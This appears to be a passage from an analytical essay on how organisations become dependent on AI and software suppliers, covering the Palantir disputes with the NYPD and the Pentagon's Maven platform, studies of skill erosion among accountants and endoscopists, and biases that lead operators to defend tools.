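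But the office will rebuild either none of its workflows or all 90 at once, so it will never face just a fifth of the work. Rebuilding all 90 with six months' notice would occupy six people full time. That work would fall to whoever is in charge then, while the person who builds a workflow gets credit for the savings now. Each added workflow also raises *S*, so the supplier can become a little worse or more expensive before the office would benefit from leaving. Someone therefore has to watch the total, for example by capping it at what the office could rebuild within the notice it expects to get.

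The straight line is a simplification, because workflows share parts and the ninetieth may be quicker to rebuild than the first. Coding agents can also do much of the rebuilding. If they cut the 40 hours of rebuilding per workflow to 10, the total after a year falls to 2,700 hours, two thirds of it spent on checking. But workflows that feed into one another add time, because a change in one means retesting the next.

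### What the New York police could take away

The New York Police Department had used Palantir's software since at least 2012 to combine arrest records, licence-plate readings, parking tickets and other data, and to chart connections between people and crimes. In February 2017 it announced internally that it would cancel the contract and move by July to Cobalt, a system made of IBM products and the department's own software. According to BuzzFeed News' *There's A Fight Brewing Between The NYPD And Silicon Valley's Palantir*, the department thought Cobalt was cheaper and easier to use, and valued having more control over it. The department and Palantir argued over the analysis that the police had produced with the software, not over the raw data.

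The police department declined to comment, so its side comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said the police asked in February for a copy of the analysis and a key for translating it into Cobalt. Palantir delivered a file in May but withheld the key, arguing that it would expose the company's intellectual property. The police then asked Palantir to do the translation itself. In June it sent a readable file, but the police found only the data they had put in.

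Palantir's spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that customers' data and analysis were available to them "at all times in an open and nonproprietary format". That contradicts the police account, and the dispute was unresolved when the story ran, days before the planned switch. The two sides may have meant different things by "analysis". When an investigator decides that two names belong to one man and that he drives a certain car, the software stores those decisions as links between records. A file can contain every record in an open format and still lack the links, or hold them as codes that only the original software can interpret.

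Just Security's *Palantir Contract Dispute Exposes NYPD’s Lack of Transparency* drew on Palantir's contract with another city department, which let Palantir keep all rights to its products and documentation and barred the customer from exporting Palantir's "technical data". Just Security inferred that Palantir had a financial interest in keeping the analysis, but the quoted terms don't show that Palantir owned it. If a translation key counts as technical data, however, a customer could own every link in its files and still be unable to use those links in any other system.

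The police could still leave, but lock-in made leaving slower and more awkward. They had a perpetual licence, so they could keep looking up old analysis in Palantir's software, though without upgrades or support. Investigators would have had to switch between two systems on a single case.

Palantir's (2026) terms of service for British public bodies are clearer about ownership. The customer owns the analytical outputs and business logic it creates and has 30 days after the contract ends to retrieve them, although the retrieval clause doesn't specify a format. In *Interoperability*, Palantir also promises that it stores data in open formats and that other programs can read the objects and links in its data model. A customer can test this by exporting one closed case, loading it into another system, and counting the links that someone new to the case can recover.

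The same terms forbid customers from using or viewing Palantir's technology to design software that performs similar functions. A police force bound by these terms that wanted to build its own Cobalt would need legal advice before its designers opened the old system.

A language model's internal reasoning is a new kind of material that customers may not be able to take with them. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic charges for its models' reasoning but returns the raw version encrypted, so only Anthropic can read it. An organisation that needs a lasting record of why a model flagged a transaction has to ask for the reasons in the visible answer.

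### Approvals and connections

A security approval usually covers a particular product on a particular network. The product already in use needs approval only for changes, while a rival needs full approval, even if it is better. The Pentagon's approvals can take up to 18 months, though the department is reviewing the process, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). Michael gave this as a reason for the department's reliance on Claude, saying in remarks quoted by CSIS that connecting a model to classified systems takes so much work that he could not simply turn on a few others.

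Connections accumulate because each one makes the tool more useful to the people who already use it. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources through Maven in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. If reconnecting each source to another platform took 20 hours, an illustrative figure, reconnecting all 179 would take 3,580 hours. Outgoing connections are harder to count because other teams can build on a tool's output without telling the people who run the tool.

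Older systems also disappear. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) says the Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. Closing an old system saves money and spares people from entering everything twice. It also removes their fallback, so the inventory should list what the tool replaced and whether anyone could still turn it on.

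### A replaceable model on a permanent platform

In early March 2026, a memo from Davies ordered the Pentagon to remove Claude. Within days, on 9 March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed that Maven, the platform that used Claude, become a permanent "programme of record" by the end of September.

DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* explains that a programme of record has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. (CJADC2 is the military's plan to connect its sensors, weapons and decision-makers.) Virginia Burger, an analyst at the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, said that no Pentagon programme can get a more permanent position. Feinberg also moved Maven's contracts to an existing Army agreement with Palantir and made another office responsible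 for Maven's security approval.

*Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Standard, named Maven's use of Claude as a possible complication. By October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, was saying that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact, according to Stan's (2026) *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports that he named models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as replacements, along with open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Sankar had every reason to describe the change as painless, but several models do seem to have replaced Claude.

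Over the same months, the platform became harder to leave. Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September, according to a senior official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). On 1 October, a new licence opened it to every Marine Corps command, including the reserves. Four days later, the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

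The platform probably made the model easier to replace. Palantir's commercial customers can choose among models from a catalogue, and CSIS attributes Maven's narrower choice to the classified networks it runs on. Depending on such a platform instead of a single model can make sense, since the best model changes every few months, but one company's price, terms and reliability then affect everything that runs on the platform.

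Permanent status has advantages. In his memo, Feinberg promised stable funding, rigorous testing and clear accountability. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that the armed services don't take on training and maintenance until a system becomes a programme of record. But a former senior defence official worried that if Palantir made Maven the military's only command-and-control platform, it "would lock them in for a decade." Congress and the Pentagon can still cancel a programme of record, but its funding is already planned, while a rival has to find new money.

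Public accounts don't make clear who owns Maven. Terrill describes it as government-owned software that Palantir developed. Stanley called it "Palantir's software-as-a-service product" in a demonstration quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*. An owner might hire another firm to maintain the software, but a customer that rents it as a service normally has no copy of its own. The government may own some parts and rent others, in which case an inventory should list them separately.

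Smaller contracts can also continue after a decision to consider other suppliers. The London mayor's policing office blocked the Metropolitan Police's plan for a long-term Palantir contract and told the force to open the work to competition. It then extended the existing pilot by 12 months so that the force would not lose the capability in the meantime, according to Police Professional's *MOPAC grants MPS a 12-month extension to Palantir pilot*. An inventory should therefore count both the months left on the old contract and the time a new purchase takes. But some customers do leave, such as New York City's public hospitals, which have paid Palantir almost $4 million since 2023 and are letting their contract end, The Intercept (2026) reported.

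### Fewer people and faster expectations

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. Clubic reports Sankar as saying that planning a day of 1,000 strikes used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. If two weeks means ten eight-hour days, the work fell from 4,000 person-hours to four.

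Both comparisons probably overstate how much labor the tool saves. An exercise is easier than a war, sensors and networks improved a great deal in the twenty years after the invasion of Iraq, and Sankar sells the software. But even if the tool only lets one person do the work of ten, once a manager has reassigned the other nine, the remaining person can't do it all by hand.

The measure is the time the current volume of work would take without the tool, divided by the hours available. A result above 1 means the team couldn't keep up without the tool. For the intelligence cell with 600 reports, it is 100 hours divided by 64, or about 1.6. The figure changes whenever someone leaves or the workload grows, so an office should recalculate it then as well as when it renews the contract.

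Colleagues also adjust to the faster pace. Terrill reports that, according to defence officials, the military uses Maven to process about six million pages of text a day. At two minutes a page, reading that much would take 200,000 hours, or 25,000 people working eight-hour shifts. The military almost certainly never did this by hand, so it has no old method to restore. Without Maven it would read less, and the effect would depend on who has come to rely on the extra reading.

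Such reliance can spread far beyond the original users. Stanley said that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran war, more than 340 a day. Harper reports that he then asked whether the military's supply chains could support that kind of conflict for months, and said his office was working on the problem. If the department reorganises its supply chains around that pace, people who have never opened Maven will have an interest in keeping it. An organisation can find such people by tracing each output to those who act on it and asking what they would do if it arrived a day late.

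### When the supplier leaves

A customer can lose a tool it wants to keep. In 2018, after employee protests, Google decided not to renew its contract to supply AI for Project Maven, and the contract ended in 2019. The Maven team kept using Google's algorithms, which another company maintained. In early 2020 Apple bought that company and stopped its Maven work, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), which draws on Katrina Manson's book about the project.

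The Maven team had found a way around Google's departure, but its second supplier was small enough for another company to buy. Having the algorithms was not enough either, because someone has to update software that recognises objects in drone footage when cameras or terrain change. An inventory should therefore name the company that maintains each part of a tool and record what happens to the contract if that company is sold.

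Suppliers can also cut access suddenly, as Anthropic had to do with two of its models under the government's order in June. Some contracts allow this in ordinary business. Under its British terms, Palantir can suspend a customer's access if it reasonably suspects a breach of the law or of an important term, and it can wait until it does so to give notice. A hospital that uses such a service every hour could therefore lose it without warning.

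More often, a supplier retires a model and offers a newer one. Customers don't have to find another supplier, but they still have to check that their workflows give good results. An office with 90 workflows that each take 20 hours to check would need 1,800 hours, or six people working full-time if it had two months' notice. An office that records the hours it spends on a retirement can add a useful figure from its own work to its inventory. That figure probably underestimates the time needed to change suppliers, because two models from the same company tend to behave more alike than models from different companies.

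### The case for deep integration

The connections that make a tool hard to leave often also make it worth having. CSIS reports that Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that before such technology his people spent about 3% of their time analysing data and 97% gathering it. If that is roughly right, halving the gathering time would leave about 17 times as much time for analysis. An organisation that refused to connect its data, so that it could leave a tool more easily, would give up that benefit every day to prepare for an event that might never happen.

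A long inventory doesn't mean that an organisation has made a mistake. For each item, the person responsible can ask whether the tool would work any worse without it. Maven would be much less useful without its data sources. But analysts would work just as fast if the supplier's files opened in other programs or if someone wrote down the reason for each sentence in a prompt. The organisation can loosen those ties first, because doing so has little downside.

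Other ties take more work to loosen. Suppose that keeping an office's data connections independent of its platform takes 100 hours a month and would save 3,000 hours when the office leaves the platform. The office saves time overall only if it leaves in less than 30 months. If it stays for ten years, it will have spent 12,000 hours to save 3,000. The hours saved may be worth more than the hours spent, because the office would otherwise have to work them during an emergency, but only a severe emergency would make them worth four times as much.

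## Measuring whether people can still do the work unaided

An inventory may show that a day's work would take 100 hours by hand, but that figure is only right if people still work by hand as well as they used to. In 2015 an accounting firm in Northern Europe stopped using a piece of software and found that its accountants could no longer do the work as well by hand. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) reconstruct the case from 25 interviews with 16 people at the firm, the software's supplier and a professional association. They had gone to the firm to ask about automation in general and learned of the loss of skill by chance.

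### How the accountants lost a task

The firm did the accounts of other companies, which included tracking how fixed assets such as buildings, machines and cars lost value. In the firm's country, an asset can lose value at one rate in a company's accounts and at another in its tax return, so somebody has to track the difference from year to year and adjust for it. Otherwise, the difference grows and becomes hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance, and accountants learn the work mainly by doing it.

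From 2008, specialised software did nearly all of this. An accountant entered an asset's price and chose a depreciation method, and the software did the calculations and filled in a report that looked just like the tax office's own form.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain what followed with a diagram of feedback loops. It starts with a burdensome task, which people can make lighter in two ways. They can practice it attentively until it becomes easy, which takes years, or they can leave it to the software, which helps immediately. People can in principle do both, but relying on software that never seems to fail makes them complacent, meaning they assume all is well without checking.

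Complacency made the accountants at the firm less attentive to every part of the task. They lost track of how the software turned the input into the report. They stopped keeping up with tax law, and one of them often didn't pay attention during internal training because the software already handled the rules. They also stopped checking the results. When the tax office asked about an unclear item, another accountant copied the software's suggested answer into the reply.

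People who paid less attention got less practice, and their skill declined. The task would then have been harder to do by hand, which made the software even more attractive. Bainbridge had described how unused skills fade in control rooms, and this loop adds an explanation of why people stop using those skills even when they remain legally responsible for the work.

Managers were part of a similar loop. The software saved time and reduced errors, so they saw no reason to insist on training, and the accountants became even less attentive.

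### Why nobody noticed

Everything a manager would normally look at was improving. The supplier updated the software whenever the law changed, and the tax office's questions, once a routine part of the job, almost stopped. As long as the software ran, accountants would submit the same report whether or not they understood it.

The firm had taken some precautions, but nobody tested whether the accountants could do the work themselves. One accountant was responsible for attending outside courses and teaching the others. The software could also display the reasoning behind its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at it. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think this feature may have encouraged them to rely on the software, since they knew an explanation was there if they needed one.

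Then management decided to put all accounting on one standard system, which had no functions for fixed assets. The accountant who had trained the others disliked the decision and soon left. Some months later, the tax office and clients began asking about balance sheets that didn't match. Since the change, nobody had recorded the differences between the two kinds of depreciation. The old software had done this automatically, and the accountants hadn't known it needed doing. The firm had to call in the old supplier's consultants to fix the problem.

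A manager who tested the accountants in 2014 on a list of fixed-asset tasks might well have left out the one that later caused the trouble. A better test has people do the whole job, from raw material to finished product, with the software off. Someone who knows the work and doesn't use the tool then checks the result.

The head of the unit, who knew fixed-asset accounting well, found a quicker check when she asked one of the accountants where some numbers in a tax report came from. The accountant said they came from the software's report. Any manager can easily ask that question. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues recommend looking for such warning signs because skill itself is hard to measure. A bad answer is a reason to run a proper test, though a good one doesn't prove that someone can finish the job by the deadline.

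### How the skill came back

The accountants relearned the task under pressure. They opened old client records in an offline version of the software and took out spreadsheets to work out how the software had reached its figures. They read the manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments. The firm ran workshops on example cases, made outside training compulsory and had the accountants write their own manuals. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving, and the firm was trying to automate some of the repetitive steps again.

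So this loss was reversible, but recovery was slow and depended on the old software still being readable and its supplier being willing to help. A firm that lost access overnight might have had neither readable software nor a willing supplier.

Only four of the people interviewed had lost the skill themselves, and all of them were describing the past from memory. It is also unclear how long the firm used the software. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same case, reports over a decade, while the later paper reports seven years. The earlier paper also cites research on other business software in which employees lost no skills, or came to know the system better as they forgot the task. A study of one firm can show how people lose a skill, but it can't establish how often this happens.

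Two of the accountants had joined the department around the time the software arrived and had never mastered the harder cases. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues count this as erosion too, because the software kept a needed skill from developing. But a test that compared them with their own past performance would have found little or no decline. Their employer needed to know whether they could meet the standard the work required, and only a test against that standard would have shown this.

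### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

Endoscopists are easier to test than accountants because hospitals already record what they find. Their adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, and patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reported a fall in this rate from 28.4% to 22.4%.

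At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen during a colonoscopy. The centres were taking part in a larger trial, so the tool was on some days and off others, and researchers could compare ordinary unaided examinations by the same 19 doctors in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

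The Polish colonoscopy study has a good design for measuring unaided work, because nobody had to stage a test, but it is weaker evidence that AI caused the fall in unaided performance. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its national screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the study's second period, with and without AI, against 795 in the first. The doctors were therefore busier and may have been seeing different kinds of patients. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

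The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the rate for the 14 men from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. The two centres with the highest starting rates fell the most. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

In the second period, doctors using the AI tool found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. The researchers cite a trial in which the same tool raised detection by about a fifth. If it did so here, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 21% of those patients without it (25.3 / 1.2), close to the 22.4% they found on days when it was off. Whatever lowered detection that winter seems to have done so whether the tool was on or off. Doctors becoming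 less watchful could explain this, but so could patients having fewer adenomas. Data from similar centres that never got the tool would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

The number of advanced adenomas found per examination held steady, and Margondai and colleagues consider this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But advanced adenomas are usually larger, so a less attentive doctor might still see them.

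Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, accept the fall but interpret it differently. They suggest that doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may pay more attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for proper trials. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skills after exposure to AI.

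### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its own doctors' unaided detection rate has fallen as much as the Polish doctors' did, from *p*₁ = 0.284 to *p*₂ = 0.224. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such a fall if it is real, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The standard formula for the number of examinations needed in each period is

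*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and 0.84 to the 80%. This gives 7.84 × (0.203 + 0.174) / 0.0036, or about 820 examinations before and 820 after. The Polish study had somewhat fewer in both periods, and its authors did no such calculation.

The formula assumes that examinations are independent, but examinations by the same doctor have a lot in common, and doctors may change by different amounts. If a hospital gets its 820 cases from three doctors, it will learn only about those three, however precise the result looks.

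A department can reach these numbers, but an individual doctor usually can't. A doctor who does 300 unaided colonoscopies a year would need almost three years for each period. With 100 colonoscopies in each period, the hospital could reliably detect only a large fall, from 28.4% to about 13% or lower. Van de Sande and colleagues sensibly advise hospitals to audit performance with AI and performance without it as separate indicators, but the results of auditing one doctor over a few months will mostly reflect chance.

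Testing people on prepared material takes far fewer cases than measuring their ordinary work, where most examinations contain nothing to find. Every recording or document in a test can contain a known fault. If analysts used to catch 90% of planted errors and now catch 75%, the same formula gives a required sample of about 100 errors in each period. But people who know they are being tested tend to look harder than usual.

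### A trial that found no loss

The best evidence against lasting skill loss in colonoscopy comes from Norway. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study, so the two studies did not come from rival groups.

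The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that needs no laboratory result.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the tool than before getting it. The less experienced group's apparent gain in the last column disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

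This is evidence against a large and lasting loss, but the trial could have missed a moderate one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 examinations per phase in each group to detect a change from 30% to 35%, but the formula above gives about 1,370. The experienced doctors also got no measurable benefit from the tool, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and the average examination in the last phase came 17 months later than in the first, so practice may have offset any skill they lost by relying on AI. Some of these less experienced doctors did only 14 to 25 examinations once they no longer had the tool.

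The two studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss may appear during exposure and fade after the tool is gone. If they are right, the Polish design is closer to an outage, when people lose a tool they used the day before. The Norwegian results are a better guide to a planned withdrawal, at least once staff have had some weeks to readjust. As *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, notes, the evidence is so far inconsistent.

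### When people avoid the test

Asking people how well they would manage without a tool is much easier than measuring it, but trials with software developers show that the answers need checking. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, has run two trials in which experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects, with each task randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use.

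In the first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards they estimated that AI had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved so much since then that the 19% figure no longer applies, but the misjudgement is still relevant because people who can be that wrong about their speed with a tool can probably also be wrong about their speed without it.

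METR began the second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to help, with returning developers taking 18% less time and new ones 4% less, though both results are consistent with no effect. METR considers the figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they were leaving out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

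Leaving some tasks out of a trial can greatly change its result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 5 hours each by hand and 4.5 with AI, and two take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. All ten would take 80 hours by hand and 40 with AI, a saving of half. If the developer leaves out the two long tasks, the totals are 40 hours by hand and 36 with AI, a saving of a tenth. The average task also appears to take 5 hours by hand instead of 8. An employer relying on this result would conclude that the developer could manage quite well without AI.

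Developers could still avoid doing a task after submitting it. Some were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If researchers average only over completed tasks, they leave out the ones people can't do without AI.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some developers may have been willing to work slowly for $150 but not for $50, so the trial can't show how much of the reluctance came from greater reliance on AI. Based on interviews and surveys, METR thinks developers' higher expectations of AI were the main reason, but acknowledges that the lower pay probably contributed. Whatever the reason, refusing to work without AI shows a preference and doesn't measure whether a developer can still do the work unaided.

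An employer can avoid much of this bias by drawing tasks at random from the real queue and including unfinished tasks in the results. If a slow or poor answer could hurt someone, the employer can instead test people on copies of tasks that others have already completed with the tool. Task times can also be hard to measure. Developers in the METR trial often worked on something else while an AI agent was running, and found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

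### Four days without language models

The Korean diary study in which ten people gave up language models for four days shows what a test of unaided work should examine, though it didn't measure speed or quality itself. Oh and colleagues asked participants to write an entry whenever they felt the urge to use a model, and interviewed them afterwards. People who went back to searching the web found it surprisingly laborious to think of keywords and combine the results. Several had underestimated how long ordinary tasks would take, and a private English teacher had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime. A junior developer concluded that he couldn't even catch a bug, and blamed this on copying code back and forth without understanding the surrounding code.

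Participants said they followed their own reasoning more clearly and felt that the results were their own. Some realised that they had been handing over core professional tasks. An employer who measured only the lost time would miss these benefits, though the participants' satisfaction doesn't show that their work was better.

All ten participants said that using language models had held back their skills, but nobody tested whether this was true. The researchers dropped an eleventh participant for not following the rules. They asked for at least five entries a day and received 200, the minimum for ten people over four days, so the count reflects the instructions more than how often people missed the tool. Over four days, it can also be hard to tell a lost habit from a lost skill. A longer trial would show whether the old way of searching came back by the second week.

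A few days of this kind could still help an office prepare for a formal test. If staff noted each task they postponed, simplified or gave up, the office would have a list of things to measure, including some that no manager would have thought of.

### People who never learned the task

Anthropic's engineers are among the heaviest users of AI. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025) reports on the company's survey of 132 engineers and researchers and its interviews with 53. Participants estimated that they used Claude in about 60% of their work and that it made them about 50% more productive. Some worried about losing deeper technical skills, and one sometimes deliberately solved problems without Claude to stay sharp. These findings are self-reports collected by the company that sells Claude, and the survey didn't test what anyone could do without it.

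*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, two researchers in Anthropic's own programme, did include a test without AI. In their experiment, 52 mostly junior developers learned a programming library that was new to them, and half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the group with the assistant scored 50% on average, against 67% for the others. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which people need most when they have to correct a machine's code. The group with the assistant finished the programming tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be chance.

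How people used the assistant seemed to matter, since those who asked it to explain things did better on the quiz than those who let it write the code. But participants chose their own approach, and the more curious ones might have learned more anyway. The quiz came right after a short session, so the experiment did not test what people remember a year later or what happens to skills they already had. Its findings are relevant to the two accountants who arrived with the software, so an organisation should report the results of newer staff separately.

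### From individual speed to coverage

Coverage is the share of the required work that people can do by hand in the time they have. It is the reciprocal of the inventory's ratio of unaided hours needed to hours available. Six analysts who each clear 40 reports a day by hand cover 240 of a required 600, or 40%. If they have slowed by a quarter, to 30 reports each, they cover 180, or 30%, and it would take eight analysts to clear the original 240.

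A slowdown is much easier to detect than a fall in accuracy. In an eight-hour day, 40 reports take 12 minutes each and 30 reports take 16. If the times typically vary by about five minutes around the average (the standard deviation), the office needs to time 2 × 7.84 × 5² / 4², or about 25, reports in each period. That is less than one analyst's daily output, though the office should spread the reports over all six analysts. The comparison requires times from before the tool arrived, which any office about to introduce a tool could collect with little effort.

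The 30% is still too optimistic, because someone has to decide which reports to read. Spending one minute on each of the 600 takes ten of the team's 48 hours. The remaining 38 hours are enough for about 142 reports at 16 minutes each. If one in ten summaries contains a serious error, 128 are usable, or 21% of the total. At the old speed of 12 minutes per report, 171 would be usable.

If the commander needs at least 100 sound summaries a day, 128 is enough, and the cell can still stop using its model. If the commander needs at least 150, the cell can no longer stop, though it could have when the analysts worked at their old speed.

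## How operators come to justify a tool, and how to weigh what they say

The people who use a tool every day usually know its strengths and faults better than anyone else in the organisation, but they also have the most to lose if it is removed. A supervisor deciding whether to keep the tool needs their evidence but can't assume all of it is accurate. Honest people can misjudge their own work, like the software developers who believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Capable people can also defend a tool for reasons other than its quality, and knowing those reasons helps a supervisor weigh what they say.

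### Standing by one's own choice

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because one has already committed to it. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) tested the idea on 240 business students who played a company's financial officer. About half of them chose which of two divisions should get $10 million for research. The others learned that a colleague had already chosen. All then saw five years of results, which were either good or bad for the chosen division, and split another $20 million between the two divisions.

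*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that students who had made the first choice themselves gave their division 64.8% of the new money after bad results and 46.0% after good ones. Staw attributed this pattern to self-justification. In his view, cutting the division off would have meant admitting a mistake, while giving it more money let the students keep hoping their choice would turn out well.

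The finding became famous, but it has not held up well. Armstrong and colleagues ran seven comparisons with 365 business students, using Staw's case materials but making the decision about advertising or product design. On average, students reinvested 54% after bad results and 55% after good ones. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, also found no escalation among 365 participants, who simply gave more money to the more promising projects. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, followed Staw's procedure closely with 400 people recruited online. These are the average amounts, out of $20 million, that they gave to the division chosen first:

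| Who made the first choice | After good results | After bad results |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | $11.5 million | $8.4 million |
| Someone else | $9.0 million | $7.0 million |

Participants cut funding after bad news, whoever had made the first choice. But they gave more to a division they had picked, whether it was doing well or badly. Self-justification could explain this, and so could a difference of opinion, because people who choose a division presumably think it has better prospects and may still think so later. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that Staw's students had too little information to tell which investment was better, so nobody could say that those who stuck with their division were wrong.

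A supervisor can therefore expect the person who chose an AI tool to rate it somewhat more highly than a successor would. The experiments give much less reason to expect that person to become more committed to the tool as it fails. But they may understate the problem. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* notes that most escalation studies used hypothetical scenarios. A manager whose career depends on a tool has more to lose than a student spending imaginary money.

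Staw and his colleague Jerry Ross advised companies to bring in new decision-makers partway through a project, and to reassure the original ones that their choice had been reasonable at the time. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) tested both recommendations on 123 employees of an engineering firm in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*. The employees read that $60,000 of a $100,000 sales budget had been spent on a client who would probably buy elsewhere. They could stop, or spend the remaining $40,000 for a 20% chance of recovering everything.

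Among those told that they had approved the budget, 21 of 31 carried on after hearing that their judgement had been good, compared with 9 of 29 who heard that it had been poor. Reassurance seemed to make people persist, but the two groups also read differently worded options, one about saving money and the other about accepting a loss, which may account for part of the gap. New decision-makers made little difference overall, as 26 of 58 people told that a predecessor had approved the budget carried on, compared with 30 of 60 of those responsible. I would not conclude that managers should blame people for choosing a bad tool, because people who expect blame have a reason to hide the tool's faults.

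Staw's explanation drew on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when their actions and beliefs conflict, and often relieve it by changing the belief. In a 1959 study, Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith paid students either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that some very dull tasks had been enjoyable. The students who got $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those who got $20. The usual reading is that $20 was reason enough to tell a lie, while students who had lied for $1 eased their discomfort by deciding that the tasks hadn't been so bad.

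In the same way, an analyst who has spent months recommending a tool to colleagues might come to believe in it more firmly. But in 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues reported that 39 laboratories had tried to repeat a later version of this experiment, in which students write an essay against their own view. Writing the essay shifted opinions, but students who had felt free to refuse shifted no more than students who had felt little choice. The theory predicts that they would shift more.

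### Habit and professional identity

People can also favour a tool they never chose, simply because they already use it. In 2009 Hee-Woong Kim and Atreyi Kankanhalli used status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are, to explain resistance among employees whose company was about to introduce a new enterprise system. The more burdensome employees thought switching would be, the more they resisted. Those who felt confident about the change, or whose colleagues thought well of it, expected less of a burden. Much of this resistance may have been rational, since the burden is real and falls mostly on the people who have to switch.

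In 2012, Greta Polites and Elena Karahanna argued that habit, past investment and the expected trouble of switching produce inertia, which makes people stay with their current system even when a better one is available. In their survey, people with more inertia thought the new system was harder to use and had fewer advantages. An operator's low opinion of a replacement may therefore partly reflect years spent with the old tool, and a supervisor will learn more by asking again after a month of regular use. Both studies relied on self-reports, so neither can prove what caused what.

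Some people see using a tool as part of who they are. In a 2015 theoretical article, Michelle Carter and Varun Grover called the extent to which a person does this their IT identity. They expected people with a strong IT identity to feel connected to the technology, be enthusiastic about it and rely on it. A programmer known in the office for building clever agents with one model could hear criticism of that model as criticism of their own work.

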